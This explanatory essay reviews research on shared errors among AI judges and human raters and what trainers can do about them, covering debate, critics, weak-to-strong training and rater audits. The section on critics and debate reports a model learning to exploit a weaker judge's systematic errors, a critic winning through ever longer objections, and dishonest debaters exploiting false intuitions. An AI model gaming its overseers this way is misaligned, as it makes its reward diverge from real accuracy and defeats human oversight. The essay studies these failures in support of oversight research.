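Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, but different models tend to share errors, which can make them worse at catching each other's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two large sets of multiple-choice results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set and 42% in the other. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

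Because the figures cover only wrong answers, the models' accuracy can't explain their agreement. But the comparison with random choice assumes that all wrong answers are equally plausible, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error. The figures are therefore better evidence that models make the same mistakes than of how often a majority of them is wrong.

When one model grades another, shared errors raise the grade, because the grader marks mistakes it would make itself as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), for example, a large Qwen model judged that a smaller Qwen model had answered 71% of the questions correctly and a Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

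Goel and colleagues measured how much the models' answers overlapped beyond the chance overlap expected from their accuracy. All nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

Panels of AI judges are worth much less than their size suggests. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, a standard formula from survey statistics puts their worth at

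$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven companies, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. By this formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, worth about 3.5 independent ones, and stronger dependence among the most accurate models.

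Kohli's study does the most to separate shared error from difficulty. A panel of nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli also simulated judges who made each model's typical errors at each level of difficulty but voted independently. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, whereas the real panel was right 72% of the time, hardly more often than its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question was expected. About half of the wrong answers to those questions were "contradiction", so the errors also had a common direction.

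The reference was the majority answer of 100 people, though, so some of the models' "errors" may have been correct. Because this standard always counts the human majority as right, Kohli's estimate that panels of ten people are worth four to six independent votes is hard to compare with the figure for models.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) avoids this problem by using claims already known to be true or false. Fifteen models judged each claim separately. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

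They could prove part of this without an answer key by asking models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Two models that each accept both claims must share an error. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the test misses the shared error. Like the mirrored chess positions that expose an engine's mistakes, the test can prove that errors exist but can't rule them out.

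Pairing models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share also depends on each model's own error rate, so adding a more independent model helps little if it is also less accurate.

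### Errors that AI systems share with people

Models can share errors that don't come from people. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to detect AI-generated images presented as legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between models but only 0.26 to 0.34 between models and people. Some of the models' agreement must come from some images being harder than others, but people judged the same images, so difficulty shared by everyone can't explain the whole difference.

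Everyday reasoning shows the opposite pattern. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, coffee is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. Because the coffee isn't on the stove, it gets colder, and 79% of people answered correctly. When the scenario had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose colder.

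A majority vote on the stew question would almost certainly be wrong, however many people took part. Guessing can't explain the errors, since it would have produced about 50% correct answers. In a separate group, people who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again the second time they saw it. But some participants may have assumed that the person turned on the stove to heat the stew, in which case they misread the question's purpose more than they misunderstood heat.

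Many questions that were hard for people were also hard for language models. Across 22 groups of questions, the results of one model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. That could reflect shared difficulty, but the models also missed some of the specific questions that most people got wrong.

The strongest models shared fewer of these errors. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people, so a model can learn from people's writing without picking up all of their mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan don't show whether the weaker models' errors came from that writing or from later training on people's ratings. Testing the same model before and after it is trained on ratings would help distinguish these two causes.

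## What trainers can do about errors that raters share

Conformity is probably the easiest cause to treat, because a trainer only has to collect each rater's answer before the raters talk. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether discussion after that point improves accuracy. Participants read an argument between two AI debaters about an unfamiliar technology, gave a verdict, and then discussed it for up to ten minutes in groups of two to four. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In a separate analysis that combined individual verdicts without any discussion, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more.

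Discussion did more harm among AI judges. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority changed 54% of the time and the majority 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Outnumbered judges also gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, and those with seven judges gained six percentage points from discussion.

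Trainers should also keep the labels of raters who disagree with the majority. If 60% of raters prefer an answer, a reward model trained on all the labels scores it only 0.4 points higher than the alternative. If the trainer stores only the majority's choice, the preference looks unanimous, and nobody can later check whether the other 40% knew something the majority didn't.

### Asking raters what others will say

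*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to find out whether a minority is better informed. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the claim were false, and 90% would if it were true. Suppose also that people know these figures, start out thinking the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and treat their own answer as evidence.

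- Someone who says yes puts the chance that the claim is true at $0.9/(0.9+0.6)=60\%$, and so expects $0.6\times 90+0.4\times 60=78\%$ of people to say yes.
- Someone who says no puts the chance at $0.1/(0.1+0.4)=20\%$, and so expects 66% to say yes.
- With 60% saying yes and 40% saying no, the average prediction is 73.2%. The actual share is only 60%, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of respondents would say yes, more than the average prediction of 76.8%, so "yes" would win. A majority says yes whether or not Philadelphia is the capital, so a vote can't show which is true.

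Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, and less well on a set of general knowledge questions, with 14% fewer. In other questions, dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions and art professionals priced artworks. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 artwork was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognised it only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the majority vote counted that same fact once for each of them. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting a high price when about 25% of the panel voted for it.

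Weighting votes by confidence is simpler, but less reliable. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts held with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the verdicts remained. On the Philadelphia question, however, people who were wrong were about as confident as people who were right. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists weighting training signals by raters' confidence as an open research question.

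No method of counting votes can recover knowledge that none of the raters has. Before AlphaGo, hardly any Go professional would have voted for the early 3-3 invasion, so counting their votes differently would presumably have done little to reveal that it was a good move.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the idea to AI judges by using many past answers to estimate how one model's answer predicts another's. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that these estimates can require a lot of data and can fail on new kinds of questions. The approach also assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, which is false for AI models that share errors.

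### When less communication helps

Keeping people apart can also help a community that learns by experiment. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives the example of four medical researchers who must choose between a familiar treatment and a new one that is better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. Both get mildly discouraging results, which happens 16% of the time.

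If all four see both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would have been 56% and they would have continued.

In Zollman's simulations of small communities, researchers who saw only their two neighbours' results were more likely to settle on the better treatment than researchers who saw everyone's, but they took much longer to do so.

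Less communication improves reliability only on hard problems. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, note that the better option in Zollman's model succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. When they raised 50.1% to 51%, the difference in reliability shrank to about two percentage points, and at 53% it disappeared. Less communication still slowed learning. They conclude that reducing communication is poor general advice.

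But they also found that the benefit grows when each researcher collects little evidence at a time. Professional Go was like this before strong programs existed. For ordinary rating work, having raters work independently for a short time before discussion has little downside. Longer separation makes more sense for teams developing different rating guidelines, which they could compare after trying them out.

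### Showing raters what they would not have tried

A model can explore a better option that raters have never explored. AlphaGo played the 3-3 invasion thousands of times, and OpenAI's model looked for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which few mathematicians thought worth doing.

Raters who are shown a better option often don't choose it, so they also need evidence that it works, such as the result of a test. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, showed raters three candidate answers from an AI model, in random order and each with a short rationale. When the model's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception by AI systems, and 16% on questions about values. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across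 Diverse Tasks* (2026), showed raters the model's top two answers. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5 where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could have been chance.

Raters may also reject a good option because they doubt that the model can carry it out. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a car that steers precisely and much worse for one that doesn't, so the right label depends on how well the car will drive after training.

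In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect labels. First, 46 participants watched a simulated car drive well, 46 watched it drift across lanes and crash, and 46 watched neither. All of them then compared 15 pairs of videos of the car, each pairing faster driving with more cautious driving.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the car drive well ($p=0.015$). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the car drive well. Neither group differed clearly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

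The experiment shows that a video can change raters' labels, but without a reference it can't show that the new labels were better. In a separate simulation, accurate beliefs about an agent's clumsiness usually led to better training. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the current model does. A trainer could manipulate the labels by showing only the model's successes.

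### Critics and debate

Showing raters more options doesn't help if they can't follow the reasoning. Where someone can check the result, trainers can avoid this problem by rewarding outcomes, subject to the limits of outcome data. For other questions, trainers have tried to make judging easier by having an AI critic point out flaws, or by having two AI debaters argue for opposite answers.

Early experiments with debate were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges who could not read the source text were wrong in 22% of sessions with a single AI adviser and in 12% of debates. But *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that some judges made mistakes because a dishonest debater appealed to their false intuitions. A false intuition shared by most people would give such a debater an advantage with almost any judge.

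Carro and colleagues tested this more directly by choosing judges so that about half began with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Some of the improvement may be an artefact, because random switching would also have moved accuracy from 41% toward 50%, and 57.6% is not far above chance.

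AI judges gained less from debate. When the researchers wrote a false belief into the judge's instructions, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. Models may treat such a belief as an order, so these results could understate how much debate helps with mistakes they make on their own.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identify two conditions for a critic to help an AI judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Three of the five pairs of models they tested on programming and logic problems met both conditions. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points with the critic's help. The other two pairs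 gained nothing. Further rounds of argument added little to the benefit of a single critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a trainer can test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

Critics also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

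| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Checking the final answer | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed a little under half the gap between the judge and an outcome reward, but only under a word limit. In preliminary runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long text.

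A single AI assistant can make raters worse at catching its mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters who saw an AI's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Showing raters two contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce the problem. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that on questions the model got wrong, panels of three raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they saw the model's candidate answers. The help had turned some of the raters' individual errors into errors they shared with the model.

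### Training strong models on weaker labels

A trainer can also accept flawed labels and hope that the model learns to judge better than its raters. Researchers have studied this since 2023, under the name weak-to-strong generalisation, by training strong "student" models on labels from weaker "teachers". The students are often more accurate than their teachers.

Student models can become more accurate than their teacher by failing to learn some of the teacher's mistakes. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 medical answers and gets 100 wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, no simple rule picks them out, and a student that looks for general patterns will mostly ignore them. If the teacher's errors all come from approving answers that follow an outdated guideline,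 the student will learn that answers following that guideline are good.

Theoretical results support this distinction. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in an idealised network the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth would reduce the student's to a hundredth. It also identifies conditions in which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all. For a simpler kind of model, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that the student can remove the teacher's noise, but that the teacher's blind spots limit how well the student can perform.

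*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that, in practice, students trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on correct ones. It also warns that confident but wrong labels can derail training when the questions change. It recommends learning when to trust the teacher, which requires some way of telling good labels from bad.

A teacher whose errors the student can't learn may produce a better student than a more accurate teacher with one simple bias. Trainers who choose raters only by their accuracy could therefore end up with a worse model.

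Systematic errors are also harder to escape because repeating a question doesn't remove them. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that the only way around them is to reach the conclusion through different questions, without knowing which ones are affected. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training adds to the problem, because optimisation leaves an AI system's mistakes concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to notice them.

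### Discounting labels that look biased

The formula that predicts a rater's preference from the gap between two answers' scores can multiply that gap by a constant, $\beta$. This constant represents the rater's "rationality", or how closely their choices follow quality. Trainers normally use the same $\beta$ for every label.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose adjusting it for each label. An AI judge estimates the probability $D$ that the rater's choice reflects a known cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The label then gets

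$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}},$$

which falls toward zero as $D$ rises above the threshold $\theta$. The constant $k$ sets how sharply it falls.

Suppose three raters prefer the biased answer and one prefers the correct answer. If all four labels have the same $\beta$, the biased answer gets the higher score. The correct answer scores higher if the label favoring it has a $\beta$ more than three times that of each other label.

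Horter and colleagues tested this on simulated labels, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer. The starting model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed $\beta$ lowered this to about 1.7%, while training with the adjusted $\beta$ raised it to 67.6%.

The gain depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. Compared with fixed-$\beta$ training, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge detected over 85% of the time. It rose by at most one point for the four biases on which the judge was close to guessing. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because for some biases it tended to point to the wrong answer. The method can therefore correct errors that psychologists have already described, but not errors that the judge shares with the raters.

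### Auditing raters with a superhuman system

Trainers could look for unknown shared errors by testing their raters in fields where a superhuman system or some other strong reference exists. Shi and colleagues came close to this. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including some about unsafe plans, deception and social bias, and used the datasets' answer keys as the reference. Unaided panels of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and the best model 65.3%, so the models were not superhuman.

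The panels were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of all the questions. The panels' errors correlated with a model's errors at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models. Human raters can therefore add information even when they are slightly less accurate than a model.

A full audit would also ask why the raters went wrong. It could work like this:

1. Choose about 1,000 questions with strong references, such as solved endgames, checked proofs or later and sharper measurements. A program's evaluation should count only if it passes the tests for trusting one. The sample must include ordinary questions as well as famous reversals.
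2. Have 25 raters answer each question alone, state their confidence and predict what the others will say. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on about 17 questions. If it is wrong on 200, most of those errors are shared. This takes 25,000 judgments, fewer than Shi and colleagues collected.
3. Give the questions that the majority got wrong to new raters, and use the earlier tests for conformity, search cost and cognitive limits. Change one condition at a time: let some raters see each other's answers, give others a hint or some practice, and have others study the answer before trying similar questions.
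4. Use the results to choose a remedy for similar questions that have no reference, and test that choice first by pretending that one field with references has none.

The last step is the most doubtful, because error rates vary so much between subjects. In the study by Shi and colleagues, showing candidate answers raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness, but lowered it by 26 on one set of factual questions. The researchers also fitted rules for choosing between the raters and the model, and tested them on new questions. Averaged over 260 set-ups, even the best rule did 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two sources.

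If an audit finds a specific pattern, such as a preference for long answers, in several unrelated fields, trainers have reason to expect it in other fields too, but they can't assume that an accuracy figure from chess applies to medical advice.

UK AISI suggests how trainers might use a rough upper limit on how often raters are wrong. If people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which, the critic in a debate could be allowed to change the human answers on up to 1% of questions. The critic could then usually defeat a conclusion that depends on one human judgment by changing that judgment, but a conclusion with many separate lines of support could survive.

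It is hard to decide which questions the 1% should refer to. Raters may be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer the argument so that raters mostly see questions from that 1%. Auditors would therefore have to sample questions from the trained model's output and repeat the audit as the model changes. A commenter on UK AISI's proposal also asked how anyone could measure the error rate without correct answers to compare with. One reply was that expert teams with more time can sometimes provide better answers, but this helps only with errors that extra expertise removes.

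### Judgments of value

Much of what raters judge will never have an answer key like a chess tablebase. Nobody can look up how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving, or how much privacy to give up for safety. An audit may therefore seem useless for the questions where developers depend most on human feedback.

But value judgments often rest on factual beliefs. In the study of mental health responses, one psychiatrist gave low marks to answers that did not remind users they were talking to an AI. If the reason is that reminders stop people from relying too heavily on the chatbot, an experiment can test whether they do, but it cannot settle whether people have a right to be told.

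A trainer could ask raters which facts their judgment depends on, show them the best evidence on those facts, and let them judge again. If their ratings move closer together, part of the disagreement was factual. The reasons raters give may not be the real ones, since people in the choice blindness experiment readily explained choices they had never made. A better test would be to randomly vary the evidence raters see and check whether their ratings change.

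Some disagreement will remain even when people accept the same facts, and counting it as error would misuse the method. A Go move wins or loses whatever professionals think of it, but on a moral question the view of a majority, a philosopher or a more capable AI system is another opinion, and agreement with it doesn't measure accuracy. Finding out why people hold a moral view doesn't settle the question either. Someone may have come to believe in equal rights because everyone around them did, and that doesn't make the belief false.

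The surprisingly popular method has the same limit. Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for disputes about artistic merit, but in their test people estimated the market price of artworks, which is a fact. Their proof assumes that there is a correct answer and that people have evidence about it. Without a correct answer, the method would only identify the view whose support people had underestimated.

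Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of letting an AI judge overrule people's stated preferences, but defend it because psychologists have established these biases through long-running experiments. This is a good defence for the gambler's fallacy, because people's answers can be checked against probability theory. It is weaker for the sunk cost fallacy, which their tests also covered. Someone who finishes a failing project may be doing so because of what they have already invested, or to keep a promise to the people who depend on it. A trainer would need to know which reason applied before discounting that person's label.
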